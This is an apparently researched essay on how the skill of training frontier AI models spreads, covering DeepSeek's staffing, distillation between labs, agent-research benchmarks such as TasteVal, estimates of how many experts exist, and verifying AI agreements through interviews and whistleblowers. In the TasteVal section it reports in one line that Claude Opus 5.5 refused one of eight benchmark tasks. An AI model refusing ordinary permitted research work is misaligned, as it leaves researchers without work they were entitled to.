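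The records have serious gaps. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, so they would miss a company job if the company published nothing under the person's name. The list of employers includes a children's hospital, a maker of fuel cells and several drug companies, and some of these records probably belong to other people with the same name. Such mistakes would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, while the missing jobs would hide real contact with industry.

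In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, the same researchers covered seven papers and 356 authors. The share with careers only in China was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271. But among the 31 people on every paper, the number with such careers fell to ten, from 14 a year earlier. These should be the same 31 people as before, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the drop probably reflects new or corrected records more than a change in the team.

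DeepSeek's staff seem to have had plenty of experience, but they learned much of what they knew from one another. The company released a model with 67 billion parameters in January 2024, one with 236 billion in May, and V3, with 671 billion, in December. It reported that it never had to roll back the V3 training run. A team that trains three increasingly large models in a year can develop much of the skill it might otherwise have had to hire.

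The study therefore counts against the idea that a newcomer has to hire from the leading labs. It doesn't rule out that DeepSeek's engineers learned from them in conversation, at conferences or through former colleagues.

### Rich companies that struggled and poorer ones that kept up

Many developers found Meta's Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointing. Meta had trained large models for years and had far more money and chips than DeepSeek, so it should have found it easier to stay near the frontier. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed model. Meta then hired many researchers, and a year later Epoch AI was still waiting to see whether this had worked.

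This might show that a company can't buy transactional knowledge, Sims's term for the skill of working together. But Meta may simply have made poor technical choices or changed its plans too often.

Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, caught up quickly by spending heavily on computing. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models probably used more computing than models of their quality needed. Cottier had described roughly the same use of money in place of experience, on a much smaller scale.

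Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But by July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) attributes this to China's talent and resources, and argues that copying alone can't explain how narrow the gap was.

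### Learning from a model's answers

Some teams have tried to get around missing know-how by distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training their own model to produce similar ones. They do not need to know how the stronger model was trained.

Distillation can work much better than reproducing the training. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 per cent on AIME after DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers, compared with 47 per cent after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and 50 per cent after ByteDance's. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas pretraining uses trillions.

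This resembles packaging a skill in a device, the last of Collins's four ways a skill can become routine. A company that relies on distillation can learn what a good answer looks like without learning how to produce a model that finds such answers on its own.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, considers DeepSeek's share too small to have made a noticeable difference. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that the other two shares together come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to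 meaningfully improve a model's later training.

These are one company's figures about its rivals, but other evidence suggests the practice is common. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction, by American developers who build products on Chinese open models.

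Distillation also requires know-how. Lambert reports that a strong teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, for reasons researchers can't easily predict. The best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model, and a team has to find it by experiment, just as it has to find a good mix of web data.

The student model's size also matters. Epoch AI gives AIME scores for R1 and several models that learned from it. R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while the student with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7, the one with 7 billion 55.5, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9. Even the largest student was 9 points behind R1 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but it was only 3 points behind on a set of mathematics problems, so the mathematics results alone would overstate how much of R1's ability had been copied.

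Most importantly, reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts. An answer from Claude can show a student model how to begin, but not which of its own mistakes to correct. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers are a start, but a team still has "A TON of work" to do before its model approaches Kimi K3. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as companies do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save a follower several times as much computing as it uses, but not ten times.

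### Patel's argument about data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that data must be the main source of progress in AI because followers catch up so quickly. Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Followers can distil data from any model that the public can use, but they can't distil hyperparameters, training tricks or small improvements in design. If these explained most of the progress, Patel argues, followers would take much longer to catch up.

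If Patel is right, the skills that are hardest to pass on matter least. A newcomer could collect answers from the leading labs' models, or pay experts to write examples, and would need little of the judgement those labs' engineers have.

The argument depends on how unlikely followers would be to catch up quickly if tricks mattered most, and that depends on how easily tricks spread. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose followers would catch up within months 80% of the time if data were the main driver. If tricks were the main driver and had no way to spread, followers might do so only 10% of the time, so seeing it happen would favour data by eight to one. But if followers could hire people, read papers or reinvent the tricks, they might succeed 60% of the time, and that ratio would fall to four to three.

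Hiring seems the weakest of these explanations for the Chinese companies, because few of DeepSeek's authors have a known link to a leading American laboratory. Epoch AI also believes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Hoover researchers found that 70 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. But they looked only at people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so they would have missed researchers who stayed in America and worked for someone else. Hiring probably explains more of what happened at xAI and Meta, which recruited from their rivals.

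Publication is a stronger rival explanation. ByteDance's fixes were tricks in Patel's sense, and anyone could read about them two months after R1. Lambert has also collected the published outlines of how several companies train their models after pretraining. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, had separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. Microsoft trained three specialist models, trained a single model on their answers, and then trained that model further. These outlines leave out many settings, and the ByteDance team's first attempt shows how much such omissions can matter, but a follower can still learn from them which experiments to run.

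Independent invention is also plausible. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. DeepSeek developed GRPO itself, along with a more efficient form of attention. A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese companies to look for more efficient methods.

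The timing makes pure imitation less likely. Epoch AI suggests that a follower who copied a new idea would need about three months to train a model with it, so a four-month lag leaves one month to understand and test the idea. Followers were therefore probably already working on many of the same ideas. Distillation could fit into a short gap, because a company can add another model's answers late in training without starting again. But Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 appeared too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been distilled from it, which would mean the followers did not get that close by copying the newest model.

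The lag may be longer than it looks. Lambert says the way Chinese laboratories treat benchmarks makes their models seem a little closer to the leaders than they are. Distilled models can also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse on other work.

Data can also spread without distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which companies can buy, among the American sources of Chinese ability. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that China's own data industry will meet whatever demand arises. Patel could therefore be right that data drives progress, even if distillation explains little of how Chinese labs are catching up.

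Data and tricks are also hard to separate. Patel treats reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, since the model generates many attempts and learns from the good ones. But ByteDance's most valuable fix, a rule for choosing which of those attempts to learn from, both improved the data and was a trick that nobody could have copied from a model's answers. Similarly, the R1 answers that raised Qwen's score to 72.6 existed only because DeepSeek had already worked out how to train R1.

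If the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, the followers' progress would be a better test. Companies that depend on copied data should fall behind, while those with their own methods and data should continue much as before. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

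## Whether AI agents can acquire the skill

Distillation gives a follower some of a leading model's abilities, but not the skill of training such a model. AI agents might supply that skill. These agents are models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next, and the leading companies already use them to develop new models. Anyone who can run an agent that chooses good experiments can use that skill, and can run as many copies as their chips allow.

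In Collins's cases, a skill nobody could describe spread only as fast as people could learn it from one another or reinvent it. An agent's skill is stored in its parameters and software, so its owner can copy it as files even if nobody can describe it.

### How an agent differs from turnkey equipment

The closest match to an AI agent in Collins's theory is the turnkey device, such as the machine that copies DNA. But people had to work out the procedure before they could build that machine, and it does only one job. Engineers can train an agent without first working out the skill, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, even if nobody knows why it works. Users can also give an agent a job its makers never considered, though they can't be sure the agent will do it well.

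Collins's doubts about machines concerned collective knowledge. He accepted that a machine could balance a bicycle, but doubted that it could ride one through traffic. A cyclist at a busy junction has to know when to catch a driver's eye and how the driver will take it, and the conventions differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins argued that no list of rules covers this, because applying rules to a new case takes further judgement. The conventions also keep changing, and people keep up by taking part in their society. Nobody knew how to build a machine that could do this.

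AI researchers have conventions like this too. They share a changing sense of which problems matter and how much evidence is enough, and they pick up much of it in conversation. If Collins was right, agents should do better at work with a fixed measure of success than at deciding what is worth doing.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The tested model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and training small language models, and none has a solution online.

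Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts worked under the same limits, with the same programming agent, and could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. Each model's score is a ratio:

Compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed to reach the same score

For example, if a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. The expert is whoever did best on that task, usually out of about three people.

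Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 across seven tasks, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to do an eighth task. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months, regardless of how much computing they used.

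The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists much the same caution. This caution is easy to state, so a developer could put it in the agent's instructions.

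Another test comes close to measuring intuition. Models read the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, then predicted its score. The best closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

In the previous sections, choosing experiments seemed the skill most likely to stay tacit at the frontier. *TasteVal* is good evidence against that, but only for small experiments, since 40 hours on an H100 cost only about $100. Its tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, whereas teams at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts could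 see their scores.

It is also unclear how much of what *TasteVal* measures is tacit. Seventy-two per cent of the experts' final submissions combined methods already in print, and none contained a wholly new component. The same was true of the models' submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn checked. An agent that has read far more papers than any person may therefore do well by using codified knowledge where an expert uses experience.

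### Choosing problems

*TasteVal* gives every researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems. That is harder to measure, because even experts disagree about which problems to choose. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agree, but still estimated that researchers would share the benchmark's preferences only 77 per cent of the time. A second benchmark gives a less favourable picture of agents than *TasteVal* does.

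*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave agents the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This is roughly what one would expect from Collins's argument. However, the human researchers had another year of conversations and unpublished results, which the agents never saw. A proposal can also be good without resembling anything that was published.

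OpenAI's staff seem to use agents in a way that fits these results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's agents by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share, although people may keep such decisions for themselves whatever the agents can do. Two months later, researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that an agent had helped to produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

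### OpenAI's uneven results

The November report, whose main title is also *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise could come from people learning what agents are good at.

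Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If tacit skills were the hardest for agents, monitoring would probably have the lower figure, because it seems to need experience, whereas code is among the most explicit kinds of work.

The 79 per cent may overstate the agents' skill, because most of the time nothing is wrong with a run. If there were no problem in nine checks out of ten, an agent that always reported no problem would be right 90 per cent of the time. Noticing a loss spike is also easier than deciding how far back to restart. Code for running models has to be fast on particular chips and fit software that outsiders have never seen. An agent may fail to write it because the job is hard or because it lacks information that a colleague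 could have written down. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of which skills are tacit.

OpenAI's help sessions provide more telling evidence. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. In September, OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen during 2026 and that one team had stopped holding them. Fewer people were also posting in one of the main internal channels for technical help. The laser builders learned in much the same way, by taking their failures to someone whose laser worked. If researchers now get this help from agents, it evidently doesn't have to come from a person, though the evidence is partly anecdotal. Experienced staff may also have fewer chances to teach newcomers, which was one of the concerns about weapons designers after nuclear testing stopped.

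### Whether the companies are moving faster

If agents have acquired much of the skill, the companies that use them might improve their models faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR also had no comparison group of researchers working without agents.

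OpenAI's evidence about its own pace is less direct. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing supply had also grown a great deal. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much as such figures rose, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Even a steady rate of progress would be weak evidence that agents lack skill. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so a company could need more and more help to maintain its pace. Alternatively, its researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

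### Extracting rules from experts' behaviour

Agents might also help people learn a skill that experts can't explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutors. They used real conversations in which a child makes a mistake, such as answering 99 for 6 × 9 + 2. For each mistake, they had a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

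The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used three steps that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors. They recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each one version of the guidance or none, and asked them to reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The analysis covered 456 people.

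| Guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the last version, novices scored about as well as the experts. The model needed both the examples and no limit on how many steps it could write.

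Most of the advantage over the interview version came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's steps included acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten strategies. They could describe this part of the skill but had not conveyed how important it was, which is closer to mismatched salience than to a skill beyond description. GPT-4o also marked the replies as well as writing the guidance, and its marking may favour polite answers. Cho and colleagues compared its marking with that of experienced human tutors and repeated the analysis with other models.

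In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) instead had an agent question one employee after another to find out what the columns in a company's data table meant. The agent recovered everything in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials. But the employees were language models too, and they could state each fact. The method might save the trouble of finding the right person to ask, but it could not uncover a habit that nobody had noticed. GPT-4o could in principle find such a habit, because it worked from what the tutors did.

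### Whether this would work on training logs

Training logs have some of what the tutoring study needed. They show the state of a run, what an engineer did and what happened next. The published record for just three of the *K2-Horizon* models includes 96 rollbacks, which is a fair number of examples. A model could read the logs and propose rules, such as how far back to restart after a certain kind of spike. Engineers could then test a rule by resuming from an old checkpoint, which would give better evidence than a rating from GPT-4o.

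But forty rollbacks in one run may all come from the same fault, so a rule that fits them might fail on the next model. Logs rarely show when an engineer looked at a worrying curve and decided to leave it alone, and they don't include a novice's response to the same problem, which would help a model identify what the expert did differently.

Records of people working with agents could fill that last gap. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Each of those tasks could give the company a record of what the agent tried and how a researcher corrected it. Such records would closely resemble the pairs of replies from novice and expert tutors, and a company with hundreds of researchers would collect many of them without asking anyone to write a manual.

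The method therefore seems likely to work for monitoring runs and tracing errors, where there are many examples and people can check the result. It would probably help less with choosing large experiments, because there are few of them and nobody recorded the ideas people rejected in conversation.

### Who can use the skill

If an agent has a skill, anyone who can run the agent and pay for the computing can use that skill. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so a newcomer can already buy access to whatever skill *TasteVal* measured. But the company that sells a model can withdraw it, refuse certain customers or train it to refuse certain work. A model with published parameters is much harder to withdraw. If such models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the closed models will keep an advantage of about a factor of 2.5 in the efficiency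 of experiments.

The laboratories also have stronger agents that they haven't released, and they can use a new model internally before anyone else gets it, as The Rundown AI notes. The gap between a leading laboratory and its customers is therefore wider than a comparison of public models suggests.

Heavy use is also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A laboratory pays less than the list price to run its own models, but an outside team of twenty that worked the same way might have to pay $12 million a year, plus the cost of the chips the agents' experiments run on.

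Using agents well may require its own know-how. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone must have written that information down before Anthropic could remove it, so it is concealed knowledge, and a rival who buys access to the same agents doesn't get it.

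## How many people can train a frontier model

As long as AI agents need people to direct them, the number of people who know how to train a frontier model limits how many organisations can do it. Published estimates run from fewer than 150 to hundreds of thousands. The people who gave them were counting different groups, and most had a reason to prefer a high number or a low one.

### Where the estimates come from

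The lowest figure comes from David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then ran Google's work on PaLM. In August 2025, Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* that there were probably fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to train a frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150.

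Luan had worked with many of these people, but he also stood to benefit from their scarcity. Amazon hired him and other leaders of his start-up, Adept, in June 2024, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. In the interview, he defended what companies paid experienced people as rational because there were so few of them.

Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, gave a similar answer in December 2024 in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*. When the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, Rao said "Yeah." He was recruiting such people and had sold his previous company to Databricks for $1.3 billion. An opinion essay in The Blaze, *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, attributes a much lower figure to him, "only a couple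 hundred people in the world".

Luan also agreed that the total was probably below 1,000. But both interviews were for The Verge, and the interviewer suggested the number both times, so the two answers are weaker evidence than two separate counts would be.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave CNBC a far higher figure in August 2025. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, quotes him as saying that there were probably tens or hundreds of thousands of people "capable of doing this kind of work". He meant discovering the ideas still needed for superintelligence, which is harder than training a model by known methods, so he must have been counting people able to do the work, whether or not they had ever done it. Meta had been offering his staff packages of $100 million or more, so he had a reason to suggest that many others could do their jobs.

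Other estimates are based on documents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They added up the contributors listed for six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish no such lists, the researchers raised the figure to about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies.

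The same draft treaty mentions a common belief that only hundreds of these people are critical. The only evidence it cites for this is a guess Luan made in an interview.

Contributor lists are an uncertain guide to how many people a frontier model requires, because companies decide for themselves whom to list and what "core" means. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom OpenAI called 85 "core", and 1,254 to Gemini, of whom Google called 712 core. Gemini probably did not need eight times as many essential people as GPT-4. Counts of the same list can also differ. Two research groups counted 529 and 559 names for Llama 3.

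| Estimate | Whom it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People fit to lead a very expensive training run | Luan's judgement |
| About 650 | Those leaders and the most valuable contributors | Luan's judgement |
| Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | An interviewer's figure, which Rao and Luan accepted |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff of the leading AI companies | Contributor lists, nearly doubled |
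| About 70,000 | People who attend the main AI conferences | Attendance estimates |
| Tens or hundreds of thousands | People able to do the research if someone hired them | Altman's judgement |

These estimates could all be roughly right, because they count different groups. The small ones count people who could lead a project now, the middle ones count people who contribute to such projects, and the largest count people who could learn to. A company that wants a frontier model next year has to hire from the small groups, while a government assessing who might build one in five years has to consider the large ones.

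### What the theory predicts

If people can learn to train a frontier model only by working with someone who already can, their number grows much as a population does. Suppose 500 people have the skill, each of them trains one newcomer every two years, and 10 per cent leave the field each year. Training then adds 50 per cent a year and departures take away 10 per cent, so the number after t years is

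N = 500 × 1.4^t

That gives 700 people after one year, 980 after two and about 1,370 after three.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. After three years there would be about 760 people if each expert trained a newcomer every four years, and about 3,430 if each trained one every year. The formula also assumes that newcomers can teach as soon as they have learned. If they needed three more years of experience first, the original rates would give about 970.

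Luan thinks large projects have room for only a few people. Programmers can divide a word processor into parts and build each one separately, but every choice in training a model affects all the others, sometimes unpredictably. He compared a training team to a sports team, which is better off with ten of the best players than with a hundred average ones. If he is right, newcomers have few places to learn, and paying experts to teach won't let them train many more people.

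If people can instead learn from documents, or leave much of the work to software and agents, the number of capable teams should depend on money and chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) illustrates this possibility, projecting about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is based on investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and past patterns in the number and size of models, and does not include a limit on the number of skilled people.

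Over those three years, the number of models would grow about sevenfold, while the number of experts, 500 in the example, would grow less than threefold. Experienced people would be in short supply unless each team trained more models or managed with fewer experts. If the models still appear on schedule, that would be some evidence that a shortage of skill was not holding developers back.

### How to tell which is happening

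A fast rise in the number of teams would not show which of the two explanations is right, because more chips also mean more large projects on which newcomers can learn from experts. Other observations would distinguish the explanations better.

| Observation | If skill passes only by contact | If people can learn it from documents, software or agents |
|---|---|---|
| Early staff of successful new teams | Almost always include someone from an experienced team | Often include nobody from one |
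| Time a newcomer needs | Much shorter beside an expert | Similar with or without an expert |
| Several experts leave a team | The team's next model suffers | The team carries on much as before |
| A team has chips but no experts | It keeps failing | It succeeds after wasting some computing |
| What comes before a rise in the number of teams | Experienced people change jobs | Chips get cheaper, or better guides and tools appear |

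DeepSeek is evidence against the contact explanation, because few of its staff had any known link to a leading American laboratory. Meta's experience may support it. The Blaze's essay reports that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the paper on Meta's first Llama model had left by 2025, and that many of them went to Mistral, a new company in Paris. Llama 4 disappointed many developers that year, though the departures may not have been the cause.

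Luan's account of how newcomers learn fits either explanation. He said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. Weapons designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, which suggests that model training is easier to learn. However, he added that the newcomers had worked with the right people, and that a company should surround its junior staff with a few colleagues who had learned from earlier training runs. He was also describing the most successful newcomers, and the typical one may take much longer.

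A useful study would compare newcomers of similar ability who had the same chips and documents, only some of whom worked beside a veteran. If those who did took three years to learn the work and the others took six, working beside a veteran would save a lot of time. If the others took three and a half, a company without veterans would be at only a small disadvantage.

### Why a count of experts goes out of date

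Rao and Luan were talking about people who could build a new frontier model. Far more people can build a model as good as last year's best, and their number grows as people publish explanations and tools improve. Cottier estimated that a team of four with modest experience could match GPT-3 for about $10 million. OpenAI's project two years earlier had a core team of about 25.

Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is that more than 200 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only about 11 with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest. The forecast assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, so a run as large as one year's largest would be only about a hundredth the size of the largest three years later.

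Experience at the frontier also loses value when training methods change. Luan pointed out that each change gives newcomers an opening, because the leaders have spent years perfecting the old methods. When models began to handle images as well as text, developers had to discard much of their work on making text training efficient, and he thought this helped Google catch up. The arrival of reasoning models also helped DeepSeek catch up.

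Luan's figure of 150 therefore refers to the people he trusted with the methods of August 2025. Some of their skill has since been published or built into AI agents, and other people have learned methods that did not exist then. Anyone who uses the figure in a policy should treat it as specific to August 2025.

The number of people who matter also depends on the policy's purpose. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used. Many more people can manage a run of that size than could lead one at the frontier. A policy covering only the top few hundred experts might be enough to slow the invention of new methods, but it would leave out most of the people able to exceed the treaty's limit with existing methods.

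### Checking an agreement through people

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips, because they are expensive and come from few factories. Research needs far fewer chips than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a MIRI colleague's finding that developers worked out about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No inspector could reliably find every group of eight chips. An idea that works in a small test still needs a larger test, which is easier to detect. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the early work if they could also keep track of the researchers.

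The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. Inspectors could also track where these people worked and place auditors in companies that used to train frontier models. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum, along with their family.

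Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most technical measures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected both to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, while most of the other methods they examined needed years of development. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

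In a post on covert projects, a member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, the methods used at the frontier would improve at about a third of the present rate. The post suggests that the problem "doesn't look very hard" if inspectors only have to watch 500 particular people.

How long that slowdown lasted would depend on whether the skill is tacit. If newcomers can learn only from those 500, removing them would also remove the teachers, so replacements would appear slowly. If they can also learn from papers, code and agents, other people would replace the 500 within a few years, and the list would have to grow to cover them. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier development. Watching that many would cost much more and intrude on many people who had no wish to break the rules.

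### Whistleblowers and the size of the team

Baker and colleagues rely on a different advantage, which is that a large group finds it hard to keep a secret. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting a violation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the independent chance that each person exposes a secret project, is 0.5 per cent. A project with 287 people, the number of listed contributors to GPT-4, would then have a 76 per cent chance of exposure. One with 11 people, the size of the core team for OPT-175B, would have about a 5 per cent chance.

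In practice, people do not decide independently whether to talk. A government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so each person would be less likely to talk, and the same fear would keep everyone quiet. But people outside the research team, such as builders, electricians and equipment suppliers, might also talk. The calculation mainly shows that automation matters for secrecy, because agents could replace 250 people who might reveal the project.

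In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that whistleblower programmes work better when they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. Since every case involved someone who spoke up, the study can't show how often people in the same position stayed silent. The American financial regulator's programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

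### What interviews and registers would miss

A register of experts would be most useful for noticing patterns in who leaves public work. One engineer who leaves a company may be retiring, but it is more suspicious if a data specialist, an expert in running thousands of chips and several people who have trained large models all disappear from public work within the same few months.

Inspectors should look for combinations of specialists, because one expert is seldom enough for a frontier project. Rao said that scaling up a model takes infrastructure specialists as well as AI researchers, and Epoch AI points out that different people may have the skills to coordinate chips, do the engineering and invent algorithms. They would also need to learn to work together, which is the transactional knowledge that Sims described in weapons laboratories. A small team that only wanted to match an older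 model could manage with much less expertise, and its members might not be on any register.

A register would also miss people who learned after inspectors drew it up. Luan said newcomers from physics and quantitative finance can make a large difference very quickly. A list compiled in 2023 from American companies' papers would have included few of the people who later built DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors could widen the list to everyone in neighbouring fields, but they would then have to look into many innocent job changes. If a tenth of the 70,000 people at AI conferences change jobs in a year, that is 7,000 moves.

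Interviews have a similar problem. Suppose that 20 of 5,000 researchers are breaking the rules and lie about it, and that interviewers suspect 90 per cent of those who lie and 10 per cent of those who tell the truth. They would suspect 18 rule-breakers and 498 innocent researchers, so fewer than 4 per cent of the suspects would have broken the rules. Interviews on this scale could suggest where to look next, but an interview alone would not justify punishing a researcher.

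Better lie detectors would reduce these errors. Scher suggests funding research into them, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this research because governments could abuse the results. Their caution seems justified, since a reliable lie detector would greatly help any government that wanted to find its critics.

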